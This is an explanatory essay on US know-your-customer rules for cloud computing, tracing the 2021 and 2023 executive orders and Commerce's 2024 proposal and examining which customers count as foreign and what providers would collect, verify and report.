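# The foreign-customer focus of US know-your-customer rules for cloud AI computing

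## Background: rented computing power and the orders on identifying who rents it

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to find out who its customers are. Banks have long had to follow them. Between 2021 and 2024 the US government tried to extend similar rules to cloud computing, the renting out of computers over the internet. The first aim was to trace hackers who rent American servers. Later the government also wanted cloud providers to report when a customer rents American computers to train a large AI model. Both requirements covered only foreign customers, so a provider would not have had to report a US company for training the same model.

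### Renting a computer, and training a model on it

The type of cloud service at issue is called Infrastructure as a Service, or IaaS. The customer rents raw computing (processing, storage and network connections) and decides what to run on it, while the provider buys and houses the machines and pays for power and repairs. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft as examples. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Seeks Input in Development of Cyber Rules* (2021) equated IaaS with cloud computing, a bit loosely, because many cloud services offer finished software. A webmail user can do little besides send email, whereas an IaaS customer gets something closer to an empty machine, which can run a shop website, a weather simulation or a hacking toolkit.

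Under the legal definition, an IaaS customer must be able to run software "that is not predefined", including operating systems. The definition comes from *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an executive order (a written instruction from a president to government agencies) that Trump issued. It is very broad, covering both shared machines and machines reserved for one customer, whether the provider helps with the set-up or only keeps the machine running. It also includes free trials, so a student with a trial server is an IaaS customer, as is a laboratory with ten thousand chips.

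A current AI model contains a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. The weights start out more or less random. In a training run, a program feeds the model data, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run for the largest models uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the chips need fast connections to each other so that they can work together.

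Few organisations can build a large cluster of AI chips for themselves. The chips are expensive, and they need a building, cooling, a fast network and a very large supply of electricity. A developer may also need the whole cluster for only part of the year. Many developers therefore rent from cloud companies, which have already paid for all this and can rent the same chips to someone else afterwards. Some of the biggest developers, such as Google, own their machines, but OpenAI trained its GPT models on Microsoft's cloud.

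Renting computing power happens to be useful to governments because it puts a cloud provider between the developer and the chips. The provider bills for usage, so it knows which account pays and how much computing that account uses, even if it never looks at the model. Anyone who wants compute visibility, meaning that the government knows who is using large amounts of computing power and for what, will eventually think of asking the cloud companies.

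### Asking, checking and telling

People use "KYC" for three different duties: identification, verification and reporting. If a company in Singapore opens an account with an American provider, identification means asking the company for its name, address and payment details. Verification means comparing its answers with a company register or a director's passport. Reporting means telling the government about the customer.

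Asking customers who they are, checking their answers and reporting to the government are separate steps. If a provider asks but never checks, its records contain only unverified answers. A provider that also checks has good records, but unless it reports them, officials don't see them until an investigator brings a subpoena or a warrant. The 2021 order covered asking, checking and keeping records. Regular reports to the government were added only in 2023, in connection with AI.

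Officials promoting the rules compared them with rules in other industries. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, points out that KYC duties elsewhere help firms spot fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism. Banks, however, also check their domestic customers.

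### The emergency of 2015

The focus on foreign customers predates worries about AI models. On April 1, 2015, President Obama declared a national emergency over hacking. In the order, *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015), he found that cyber attacks originating outside the United States, or directed by people largely outside it, posed an "unusual and extraordinary threat." He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that gives a president who has declared an emergency economic powers against foreign threats.

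He used those powers to authorize a form of sanctions. The Treasury could freeze the American property of people responsible for serious attacks on critical infrastructure, serious disruption of computer networks, or large-scale theft of trade secrets and personal data. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) explained that some hackers "may operate beyond the reach of existing authorities". An American prosecutor can do little about a hacker whose government won't hand him over, but the Treasury can still freeze his American assets.

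Obama's order defined the attacks it covered by where they came from, regardless of the attacker's nationality, and let the Treasury sanction "any person" behind one. (Trump has since narrowed this. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), a June 2025 order limits the cyber sanctions to foreign malicious actors, to prevent their misuse against domestic political opponents.) Obama's order also covered attacks directed by people abroad, which included a hacker in Moscow operating through a server in Virginia. Trump's officials next targeted hackers who worked this way.

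### The 2021 order and the disappearing tenant

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which used the 2015 emergency as the basis for regulating cloud providers. Roughly, the problem he described was that a hacker abroad could rent a server from an American provider and launch attacks from it. Investigators could trace an attack to the server, but they needed legal process to learn who had rented it, and by the time the papers reached the provider, the hacker had wiped the server and moved to another. The name on the account might be useless anyway if nobody had checked it.

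Resellers make it harder to identify who is renting computing power. A reseller rents capacity from a provider and rents it out to its own customers, so the American provider may know the reseller but not those customers. If the reseller is abroad and keeps poor records, it may be impossible to trace its customers. Trump singled out foreign resellers as making it easier for hackers to get American servers and avoid detection.

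Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring providers to verify customers' identities and keep records of each customer's name, address, national identification number, email, telephone number, and source of payment, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. Providers would also log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each access. Such logs are mainly useful for reconstructing an intrusion after it has happened. The Secretary could exempt providers with good security practices. Separately, he could restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign persons, or for foreign countries where abuse was common.

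The orders did not require providers to routinely send the government lists of their foreign customers. Providers would keep the records until someone requested them. The stated aim of the rule Commerce later drafted was to "facilitate law enforcement requests for such records" (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies).

### What SolarWinds had to do with it

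The order came about a month after the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, though the timing alone doesn't show that the hack prompted it. Hackers, whom American officials described as probably Russian, had hidden a backdoor in an update to Orion, SolarWinds's network-management program. Roughly 18,000 organisations downloaded the update. The hackers compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to Anne Neuberger, President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021).

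In a statement on the day of the order, the White House described it as closing a "longstanding, critical, security loophole" and said abuse of American IaaS had played a role in "every cyber incident during the last four years", including the SolarWinds intrusion and the one at FireEye, the security firm that uncovered the SolarWinds intrusion. The statement gave no evidence for so broad a claim. Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021) reported two days later that people viewed the order as a response to SolarWinds.

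The idea for the order predates the SolarWinds hack, if Nextgov's report is right. Nextgov reported that the order had been in the works for over two years, which puts its beginnings before January 2019. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, testified at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that the hackers did a dry run with harmless code in October 2019, and that his firm found the real implant in December 2020. The White House letter that informed Congress of the order also justifies it without mentioning SolarWinds. The hack may well have helped to get an old draft signed in the administration's final hours.

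The operation did, however, illustrate the problem well. Neuberger told reporters that the hackers had launched it from inside the United States, which made it harder for the government to see. Six days later, at the Senate hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich explained that the hackers had placed their command-and-control servers, which send instructions to the computers they have broken into, in American data centres, and that the National Security Agency may not surveil domestic networks. He asked whether the choice was deliberate. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called it "sort of an I.Q. test", which the hackers seemed to have passed. Senator Marco Rubio added that the operation had run at least partly on the infrastructure of Amazon, which had declined to send a witness.

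American intelligence agencies have wide freedom to watch foreigners abroad but much less to watch anything inside the United States. A foreigner who rents a server in Virginia therefore gets some of the protection that the law intends for Americans. A record of which customers are foreign would remove part of that protection, which largely explains why foreign customers became the target.

An identity check might not have stopped these hackers. People who can corrupt a software company's build process can presumably also get a false passport or a false American address. A check that applies only to foreigners might never be run on a customer who gives an American address.

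### "Persons" and "a foreign person"

The 2021 order is inconsistent about whose identity providers must check. In its opening paragraph, Trump wrote that the United States must ensure that providers "verify the identity of persons obtaining an IaaS account". He defined a "person" as any individual or entity, without mentioning nationality, so the sentence, read alone, calls for checks on everyone who obtains an account.

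Section 1, which contains the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce, is narrower. The regulations must make providers "verify the identity of a foreign person that obtains an Account". A foreign person is anyone who isn't a US person, a category that covers citizens, permanent residents, American entities and anybody located in the country. Every record listed in section 1 also concerns foreign persons.

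This may be loose drafting, since the same opening paragraph refers to record-keeping for "foreign transactions" and the order was plainly aimed at foreigners throughout. But there is also a practical difficulty behind the wording. A provider can't tell which new customers are foreign without asking all of them, and it can't rely on their answers without checking, because a foreign hacker has good reason to claim to be American. Trump didn't explain how a provider should find the foreign persons without examining everyone else, and he left the Commerce Department to work it out.

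### Commerce asks around

The 180 days ran out in July 2021 without a proposed rule. On September 24, the Department of Commerce published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which takes its title from the order and lists fifteen questions for the public instead of proposing a rule. Commenters had a month to reply.

As part of its first question, Commerce asked whether providers could verify foreign customers with little impact on US persons, or whether the requirement would in practice have to apply "across all customers". Elsewhere it asked how cloud companies differ from the banks and other firms covered by the Treasury's customer due-diligence rules, and what it would cost a provider to track the people behind a reseller. It also acknowledged that foreign hackers often obtain fake names and fake government documents, and asked whether it should put more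 weight on monitoring accounts over time than on checking identity at sign-up.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), summarizes the twenty-one comments received. Commenters reported that providers had no common practice for new accounts but normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Most expected the new duties to be a burden, and some thought they would fail because capable hackers would get around identity checks. Commenters "generally supported" making providers verify all prospective customers, foreign or not.

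Commerce asked whether identity checks could be limited to foreign customers in practice. Commenters generally supported checking all customers, but Commerce kept the checks limited to foreign ones. There were only 21 comments, and the people who respond to a notice in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) are not a random sample.

### AI training joins the hacking rule

On October 30, 2023, before a proposal had appeared, Biden widened the subject by signing Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI. In section 4.2(c), he told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report to the department whenever a foreign person rents their machines to train a large AI model with abilities that could be useful for hacking (Federal Register 2023). Providers would have to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Until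 Commerce set its own technical test for which models counted, the order used one based mainly on the amount of computing, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

The rest dealt with resellers. Under subsection (c), a provider would have to cut off any foreign reseller that didn't send it the same kind of report about the reseller's own foreign customers, and would pass those reports on to Commerce. Under subsection (d), providers would have to ensure that foreign resellers verified the identity of any foreign person who opened an account with them. On paper, at least, this closed a gap in the 2021 scheme.

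Subsections (c) and (d) relied on existing legal authority. In his letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden tied them to the hacking emergency of 2015 and to IEEPA, and he took the definition of a foreign person directly from Trump's order. The rule on AI training therefore got its focus on foreign customers from a rule about hackers, and with it the odd-looking condition that the model be of some use for cyber attacks.

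On January 29, 2024, Commerce combined the two sets of requirements in one proposal. It would have required providers to run written customer identification programs for their foreign customers and to report foreign training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated the concern about hackers who rent computing power and then disappear, and added that foreign malicious actors could use rented large-scale computing to train models that assist or automate their attacks. Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau, said in its press release that the proposal put "foreign malicious cyber actors on notice". Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and customer checks later appeared in the export rules for AI chips.

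The focus on foreign customers is understandable in a rule about hackers, even if it's hard to apply. The attackers who worried Obama and Trump were abroad, out of reach of the courts and partly hidden from the intelligence agencies. Dangerous AI models are a different kind of problem, because a model with dangerous capabilities has them regardless of who trained it. Elsewhere in the 2023 order, Biden defined the models that worried him most, "dual-use foundation models", by what they might do: help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyber attacks, or evade human control.

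Subsection (a) of the same section, which rests on a different statute, the Defense Production Act, applied to American developers as well as foreign ones. It required companies developing such models to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and safety test results. The interim threshold for most models was the same 10^26 operations. But that duty fell on the developer. If an American developer didn't report, the cloud company that rented it the chips had no duty to tell the government, whereas it would have had to file a report on a foreign customer.

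## Who counts as a foreign customer

Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud provider's duties depended on whether its customer was legally foreign. A Russian tourist in Virginia counts as a US person, and a German company owned entirely by Americans counts as foreign. The definitions of US and foreign persons came from Trump's 2021 order, and Commerce added others, such as "customer" and "beneficial owner", when it drafted the rule.

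### The definitions

| Term | 2021 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Person | An individual or an entity, such as a company, partnership or trust | Same |
| US person | A US citizen; a lawful permanent resident; an entity organised under the law of any US jurisdiction, including its foreign branches; or any person located in the United States | Same |
| Foreign person | Any person that is not a US person | Same |
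| Customer | No definition | An individual or entity that contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account |
| Foreign customer | No definition | A customer that is not a US person |
| Beneficial owner | No definition | An individual who exercises substantial control over a customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it |
| Foreign reseller | No definition, though the order defines a reseller account | A foreign person who has opened an account in order to provide the service, in whole or in part, to a third party (taken from the 2023 order) |
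| US IaaS provider | Any US person that offers any IaaS product | Same, with the clarification that US resellers count and foreign subsidiaries of US providers do not |

Anyone who meets any one of the four conditions in Trump's definition is a US person. That includes an American citizen living in Moscow and a Chinese student in Boston. There is no separate category of foreign person for citizens of allied countries or for foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

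Commerce explained only briefly why it included beneficial owners. It reasoned that because Trump's definition of a person includes entities, providers should also verify the individuals behind an entity's account. This doesn't really follow, because when a Delaware company opens an account, the person obtaining it is the company, which is American. But it's easy to see why Commerce wanted the owners verified too, since a hacker abroad could otherwise avoid the checks by buying an American company.

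Under proposed section 7.302(d)(1)(i), if the provider determines that a potential customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons, none of the rules apply to an account "opened for use by that U.S. person". A single foreign beneficial owner keeps the account subject to the rules. The provider must make reasonable efforts to check a customer's claim to be a US person.

### The hotel guest and the borrowed account

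If a Russian citizen visiting Virginia opens a cloud account for himself from his hotel room, the account falls outside the rules. He is a US person because he is located in the United States, and since he is buying for himself, there is no company whose owners the provider must examine.

A foreign visitor who opens an account while in the United States stops being a US person when he flies home, but it's unclear whether the provider must then verify him. Trump wanted providers to verify foreign persons who maintain an existing account as well as those who open one, which suggests that the provider should. However, his account is already exempt from the rules in Commerce's proposal that include periodic reviews. Commerce foresaw that an exempt account might need checks later if it gained a foreign beneficial owner or if the customer resold part of it to a foreign person, but it didn't mention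 a customer who leaves the country.

By contrast, a hacker who stays in Moscow and connects through a rented server in Virginia is a foreign person, because he is outside the United States. The provider should verify him, but he looks American. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes hackers using virtual private servers this way to make foreign traffic appear domestic.

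The institute also describes a robust criminal market in stolen logins for cloud accounts, many of them dormant. If the Moscow hacker buys an American company's login, the company is still the customer, because a customer is whoever contracted with the provider. The hacker controls the account but not the company, so he isn't its beneficial owner either, and under the text the account has no foreign customer.

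An American who knowingly opens an account for a friend in Moscow is a slightly harder case. The customer is a US person, but the exemption covers only accounts opened for that person's own use. On a literal reading, the rules still apply to the account, though the provider would have to find out about the friend.

### A London start-up, a branch and a subsidiary

A start-up incorporated in England with its only office in London, for example, is a foreign customer. The provider has to verify the start-up's identity and that of any foreign beneficial owners, and report the start-up if it trains a model that meets the technical conditions.

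A company incorporated outside the United States and run from London is not exempt even if three Californians own all of it, because the exemption applies only when the customer and its owners are all US persons. If the same Californians had incorporated the company in Delaware, its account would have been exempt, even if they did the same work from the same London office.

The English company would be harder to classify if it opened a second office in Boston. The definition of a US person includes "any person located in the United States", and a person can be a company. Commerce's proposal gives no test for where a company is located. If a small sales office were enough, many foreign corporations would be US persons, which Commerce is very unlikely to have intended. The location of a company's headquarters or main place of business would be a more sensible test.

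Whether an American company's overseas operation counts as foreign depends on its legal form. A branch is legally part of the company, and the definition of a US person expressly includes foreign branches, so the Frankfurt branch of a New York bank is a US person. A subsidiary is a separate company, so a Frankfurt subsidiary organised under German law is a foreign person even if the New York bank owns every share.

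The difference between a branch and a subsidiary also affects training reports. The provider must file a report if the subsidiary rents American computers to train a large model for the bank, but not if the Frankfurt branch does. Having the New York parent sign the contract for the subsidiary wouldn't remove the reporting requirement, because proposed section 7.308 covers transactions "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person.

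### Delaware companies with owners abroad

A company organised in Delaware is a US person wherever its owners live. But if one individual in Minsk owns all of it, the company has a foreign beneficial owner, so the exemption does not apply. The provider must collect the owner's details and verify his identity.

It is harder to decide when a training report is due. In the 2023 order, Biden asked for a report when "a foreign person transacts" with a provider to train a large model. Commerce broadened this to transactions for or on behalf of a foreign person. In our case, the Delaware company makes the transaction, and it is a US person, so a report seems to be due only if the company is acting for its owner in Minsk. A shell company with no business of its own is presumably acting for its owner, but a real software company that trains a model to sell to its own customers may well not be, even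 if its owner is Belarusian.

Some of the proposal's wording supports a broader reading. The report has a space for the name of "the foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer", which suggests Commerce expected some reports in which only the owner was foreign. Elsewhere, Commerce refers to the risk of someone using American computers to train "a foreign-owned large AI model". But neither passage is part of the definition of a covered transaction.

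Commerce's four worked examples don't settle the matter, since each one involves a foreign company:

- A foreign company rents computing from an American provider to train a model.
- An American company invests in a foreign one, partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them for training.
- An American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and the model turns out to meet the conditions for reporting.
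- An American company trains a large model for a foreign client on machines housed in a third company's building.

None of the examples involves an American customer with a foreign owner. A cautious provider would probably report the Minsk case anyway, but the text doesn't clearly require it.

Now suppose the Delaware company has five owners, all in Minsk, with 20 percent each. None reaches the 25 percent threshold, so the company has no foreign beneficial owners unless one of the five exercises substantial control. (Four equal owners would each hold exactly 25 percent, and all would count.) The exemption then applies, and the provider need not verify any of the five. Because the exemption covers the whole set of rules, it seems to remove the training report requirement as well.

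If an American owns 75 percent of a Delaware company and a Belarusian owns 25 percent, the account is covered by the rules and the provider must verify the Belarusian's identity. A company that is three-quarters American can therefore get an identity check when an entirely foreign-owned one does not.

The "substantial control" test could cover some of these companies, but Commerce left the term undefined and asked for comments on it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*. If one of the five owners runs the company, he seems likely to meet the test. If he also controls a second owner's shares, he controls 40 percent and counts under the ownership test. But if the five decide by majority vote and hire an American manager, it's hard to say which of them has substantial control.

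The same problem arises when a large foreign corporation sets up a Delaware subsidiary. Only an individual can be a beneficial owner, so the provider has to look past the foreign parent to the people behind it. If the parent has thousands of shareholders, perhaps nobody indirectly holds 25 percent of the subsidiary. Whether the account is exempt then depends on whether an executive abroad has "substantial control", an unclear term.

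These rules are hard to apply because ownership information is often private. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud providers, web hosts and similar companies, complained that Commerce had set no standard for finding out how many beneficial owners an American company has, other than demanding non-public ownership information every time. It also said providers had no assurance that they could rely on the answer.

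The exemption and the training report also appear to conflict. For example, a Delaware contractor with only American owners might rent cloud computers to train a model for a client in Shanghai. The exemption seems to apply because the contractor and its owners are all US persons, but the training is for a foreign person, which section 7.308 covers. The contractor is the one using the account, though one could argue that the account isn't really for its own use. Commerce would have needed to fix this in a final rule.

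### Which clouds counted as American

Providers also had to be US persons for the rules to apply to them directly, wherever their machines were. An American company that runs its own data centre in Singapore is still a US provider, and the computing it rents out there is a US product because a US person owns it.

Foreign subsidiaries were a different matter. Some of the people who commented in 2021 had argued that including them would go beyond Trump's order, and Commerce agreed to leave them out. (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* describes this as something the bureau might clarify later, but the clarification is already in the proposal.)

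An American cloud company might have an Irish subsidiary that owns a data centre in Dublin and signs its own customers. The subsidiary isn't a US provider, so a Chinese company that rents from it faces none of these checks. The checks would apply if the parent ran the same data centre through a branch. If a Chinese cloud company set up a subsidiary in Virginia, that subsidiary would be a US provider because it is organised under US law, and it would have to verify its foreign customers.

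The proposal would still affect the Irish subsidiary if it sold its parent's computing, because it would then be a foreign reseller. According to Arnold & Porter, the proposal regulated foreign resellers only through their American providers, which had to make sure that each reseller ran an identification programme and drop any that didn't. The definition of a foreign person is the same for resellers, so a reseller in London would have to treat its London customers as foreign but could exempt an American visiting the city.

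It can be hard to tell who is a reseller. A London firm that rents American servers to run a photo-sharing site is an ordinary customer, because its users can't run their own software on the machines. If it rents the same servers out to people who can, it's a reseller. Many businesses fall in between, adding their own tools to rented computing. The proposal defines a reseller as a person who maintains a reseller account, so the Internet Infrastructure Coalition was a bit unfair in saying that Commerce had not defined the term. But the coalition was right that Commerce gave no guidance on when a rented server, combined with other functions, becomes a different product.

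### Allies, rivals and the reach of American law

The definition of a foreign customer covers allies and rivals alike. Providers would have had to collect the same minimum information from a hospital in Toronto as from a military laboratory in China. Foreign governments were covered as well, and BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies, suggested that Commerce exempt those that posed less risk.

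Trump and Commerce distinguished between countries for a separate power, which was to restrict or ban accounts. Before using it against a whole country, the Secretary of Commerce would consider how much hacking came from there and whether the country had a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States (an agreement to help with each other's criminal investigations). Canada and China would presumably be judged very differently on these factors, but neither factor affected whose identity a provider had to verify. The later chip export rules instead used the location of a customer's headquarters.

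Applying the rules to customers from allied countries risked friction with those countries. ITIF, a think tank, expected a dispute with the European Union in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), because European data protection authorities were already worried about the US government's access to Europeans' data. It also thought France could use the rules as another reason to favour non-American clouds. BSA warned that keeping customers' records for two years could cause tension with allies, many of which want companies to hold as little personal data as possible. These predictions come from groups that opposed much of the proposal, but they are plausible.

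The category didn't track the risk posed by nationality as such, because the Russian in the hotel didn't count as foreign. It didn't track how harmful a customer's activity was either, because an American criminal could do the same things from the same server. In *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) examined foreign hackers' use of American computers and gave its own summary as "abuse is abuse". Companies told the committee that they try to stop all abuse and often can't be certain whether a user is foreign. Government officials told it that abuse was a significant problem but couldn't specify which type worried them most.

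The category probably reflected how easily American authorities could reach the customer. NSTAC acknowledged that knowing whether a hacker is foreign helps to decide which agencies get involved and which legal powers they can use. Trump also complained in 2021 that legal process was too slow for hackers who kept moving between servers. This makes the odd results easier to understand. Police in Virginia can arrest the hotel guest, and a court can order a Delaware company to hand over its records. The start-up in London is harder to reach without British help, even though Britain is a friendly country.

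US-person status is still only a rough guide to whether US investigators can reach a customer. An American citizen in Moscow is a US person but is well out of their reach. A Delaware company is also a US person, but it may have nothing in the United States except a registered address. If its five owners are in Minsk, a court order won't help investigators much.

The hackers could also adapt. NSTAC found that extra requirements for foreigners would give malicious ones more reason to look domestic, and that many already did. ITIF expected them to use shell companies, stolen payment details and accounts bought from people who had already passed the checks. Some could also rent from "bulletproof" hosts, which lease servers to cybercriminals. According to *Bulletproof Defense*, guidance from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, these hosts increasingly resell capacity that they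 have stolen or leased from legitimate providers, who may not know about it.

Legal reach is an even weaker reason to distinguish foreign from domestic customers when the concern is AI training. A hacker can rent a cheap server under a false name and abandon it the next day, but a company training a very large model needs thousands of chips for weeks, at enormous expense, so its provider will usually know a good deal about it already. If a well-known London laboratory trains such a model, American officials will probably have little trouble identifying it. They may still want to know what it is training, but they could want to know that about a laboratory in San Francisco too.

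## What cloud providers would have to collect, verify and report

Commerce's proposal would have required every American cloud provider to have a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a written procedure for collecting customers' details, verifying foreign customers' identities and keeping records. The program would have covered both American and foreign customers, including those renting only a small server. Each provider would have had to tailor its program to its size, products and risks, though a US reseller could have adopted its supplier's. Commerce expected to give the industry about a year to comply after a final rule.

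### The programmer in Oslo

The Norwegian is the easier case, as long as she admits to being in Norway. Before opening her account, the provider must obtain at least:

- her full legal name
- her street address, and the places from which she will use the server
- her means of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- her email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which she connects, with the date and time of each access

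A customer applying on behalf of a company would also have to give its trading names, its main place of business, the country under whose law it exists, and its beneficial owners. Commerce dropped the national identification numbers that Trump had listed in 2021, because it thought checking them would be too burdensome and unnecessary.

Some of this information is odd to require before opening an account. An access log can't exist before the account does, so presumably the provider would add it later. BSA objected to asking where the customer will use the server, since one customer may use a cloud service from dozens of places at once.

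Next, the provider checks the applicant's answers, which it can do with documents such as a passport, other methods of its choosing, or both. It needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the applicant is. If the applicant is a company and the provider still has doubts, the provider must ask for more information about the people behind the company, including whoever signs for it.

A customer may fail the identity check, perhaps because her passport scan is unreadable or she gave a false name. The provider's program must set out when the provider will refuse an account, when it will allow access under restrictions or closer monitoring while it keeps trying to verify her identity, and when it will stop trying and close the account. The program must also offer a remedy to honest customers who fail the check.

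Commerce hadn't settled whether a customer could start using a server before the check was complete. The rule text requires verification before an account is opened, but it also asks for terms of use while verification continues, and Commerce invited comments on the point. BSA wanted immediate access, because a customer who has to wait can go to a foreign cloud instead. That makes commercial sense, but the hackers Trump was worried about needed a server only briefly, so a few days of unverified access might be enough for them.

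The provider keeps the customer's details, a copy or description of any documents, the results of its checks, and an account of how it resolved any discrepancies. It must keep these records for two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it. BSA proposed a maximum of 90 days, but Commerce seems to have the better argument. The SolarWinds hackers did their dry run fourteen months before anyone found the real implant, so under a 90-day limit a provider could have deleted the records of any server they gave up after the dry run.

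Her account also needs periodic re-checking, and a company has to tell the provider when it gains a new beneficial owner.

If a foreign customer rents many chips to train a large AI model that could be used for hacking, the provider would have to report the customer to Commerce within 15 days. The report would include the customer's name, contact details and payment details, along with information about the training run: the estimated amount of computing, the start and end dates, the type of chip, how the customer protects the model's weights, and any security incidents in the past four years that exposed weights or source code. Eleven trade associations replied in the *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that cloud providers don't readily have information about their customers' training or security practices. In many cases, the provider would have to ask the customer for it.

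### The programmer in Ohio

An American customer ticks a box to say that he is a US person. If that's true and he is renting the server for himself, the rules don't apply to his account. But a hacker in Moscow could tick the same box, so Commerce required providers to use "reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity" of anyone who claims to be a US person before exempting them.

Verifying that a customer is a US person is difficult. A name, an email address and a card number don't establish legal status, and a foreigner can connect through a US IP address. A US passport would prove citizenship, but a Chinese student in Boston is also a US person and doesn't have one, so the provider would need evidence that the student is in the United States. For a company, it would need evidence about every beneficial owner. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that Commerce never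 explained what evidence would be enough, even for a service with very little computing power.

Commerce was also inconsistent about how much information a provider must collect from US customers. It wrote in the preamble, the explanation that precedes the rule text, that a program must include the minimum data collection "for all prospective customers", and that the provider then doesn't have to verify the US customers. Under that reading, US customers would provide the same details as foreign ones.

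The text of the proposed rule applies the list of minimum details to "any potential foreign customer". From everyone else, the provider would have to collect whatever identifying information it has decided to use to determine who is a US person. The law firm Crowell & Moring read the proposal the same way in *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*.

The phrase "potential foreign customer" could mean a foreigner who might become a customer or an applicant who might turn out to be foreign. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition read it the second way, which covers every applicant until the provider determines that they are not foreign.

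A third passage is even stricter. It exempts an account if the provider "verifies" that the customer and all the owners are US persons, using the same documentary or other methods that it uses for foreigners. Read literally, this requires providers to verify US customers before exempting them from verification. That is hard to reconcile with the preamble, and Commerce probably didn't intend it, but a cautious lawyer would notice it.

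The penalties would push providers towards caution. A violation could cost a provider $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a wilful violation, the law firm DWT noted, the maximum was a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Commerce estimated that one identity check would cost $39, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition. At that rate, a provider could check more than 6,000 Americans for $250,000, so most compliance departments would check everyone.

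The industry group BSA predicted that providers would have to verify all their customers to find the foreign ones, partly by having staff read documents in different languages. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, agreed and added that providers would have to keep Americans' information too, in case Commerce audited them. The Consumer Choice Center's *Commerce Comment Letter CCC on Required KYC for Cloud Customers* (2024) raised the problem on behalf of American users, mainly as a privacy issue.

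All of these groups wanted Commerce to drop or weaken the rule, and some of them overstated the case. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a provider must verify everyone "in order to be certain" that it isn't breaking the rule, but Commerce asked only for reasonable diligence. A provider could probably confirm in a few minutes that a well-known manufacturer is American, without seeing anyone's passport.

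The Commerce Department allowed lighter checks where the risk was low, but the cheap servers that look low-risk are the kind hackers rent. It also offered no safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect a provider from punishment if a foreigner got past its checks anyway.

Commerce had already raised the difficulty in 2021. In the 2024 preamble it asked whether the proposed data would let providers "accurately distinguish" foreign customers from others, and what else they should collect if not. It also asked whether providers should have to securely delete the data of accounts that turned out to be wholly American. Deletion would have limited the intrusion, but a provider that deleted everything would struggle to show later that it had been diligent.

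### What Commerce would see each year

Apart from the AI training reports, Commerce would receive only an annual certification from each provider, without customer names. The certification would describe how the provider verifies foreign customers, how it detects hacking, and how it would notice a large training run. The provider would also give its total number of customers, describe its foreign customer bases and list its foreign resellers. A new provider would have to file a certification before accepting its first foreign customer.

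The most useful part of providers' reports might have been the section on failed identity checks. Providers would have reported how many accounts belonged to foreign customers they hadn't managed to verify, when they had opened each one, and when they would close it if the checks kept failing. Commerce could have used these figures to see where identity checks were visibly failing, but a hacker with a good false passport would have been counted as a verified customer.

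BSA saw little point in much of this, arguing that specific people, not "customer bases", carry out attacks, and that providers should file only when their programs changed significantly. Commerce planned to use the certifications to decide which providers to inspect, not to catch hackers directly. It could demand a copy of any provider's program within ten days, request an audit, and recommend fixes.

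### Renting through a reseller abroad

If the programmer in Oslo rented from a Norwegian reseller instead, the reseller's identification program would have to meet the same standards for checking customers and keeping records. Telling foreign customers from American ones would be less of a problem for the reseller than for an American provider, because nearly all the reseller's customers are foreign and it can check everyone.

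The American supplier would be responsible for its reseller's compliance. It would collect the reseller's information, file it with Commerce every year, and hand over the reseller's written program within ten days of a request.

If the supplier received evidence that a reseller had no working program, or wasn't making a good-faith effort to prevent hacking, it would have to take steps to close the account and report any suspected attacks. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller hadn't fixed the problem, or if continuing it would otherwise increase the risk of abuse. The reseller would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's AI training run to the supplier, which would have to submit the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. A supplier would have to suspend a reseller that repeatedly failed to make these reports.

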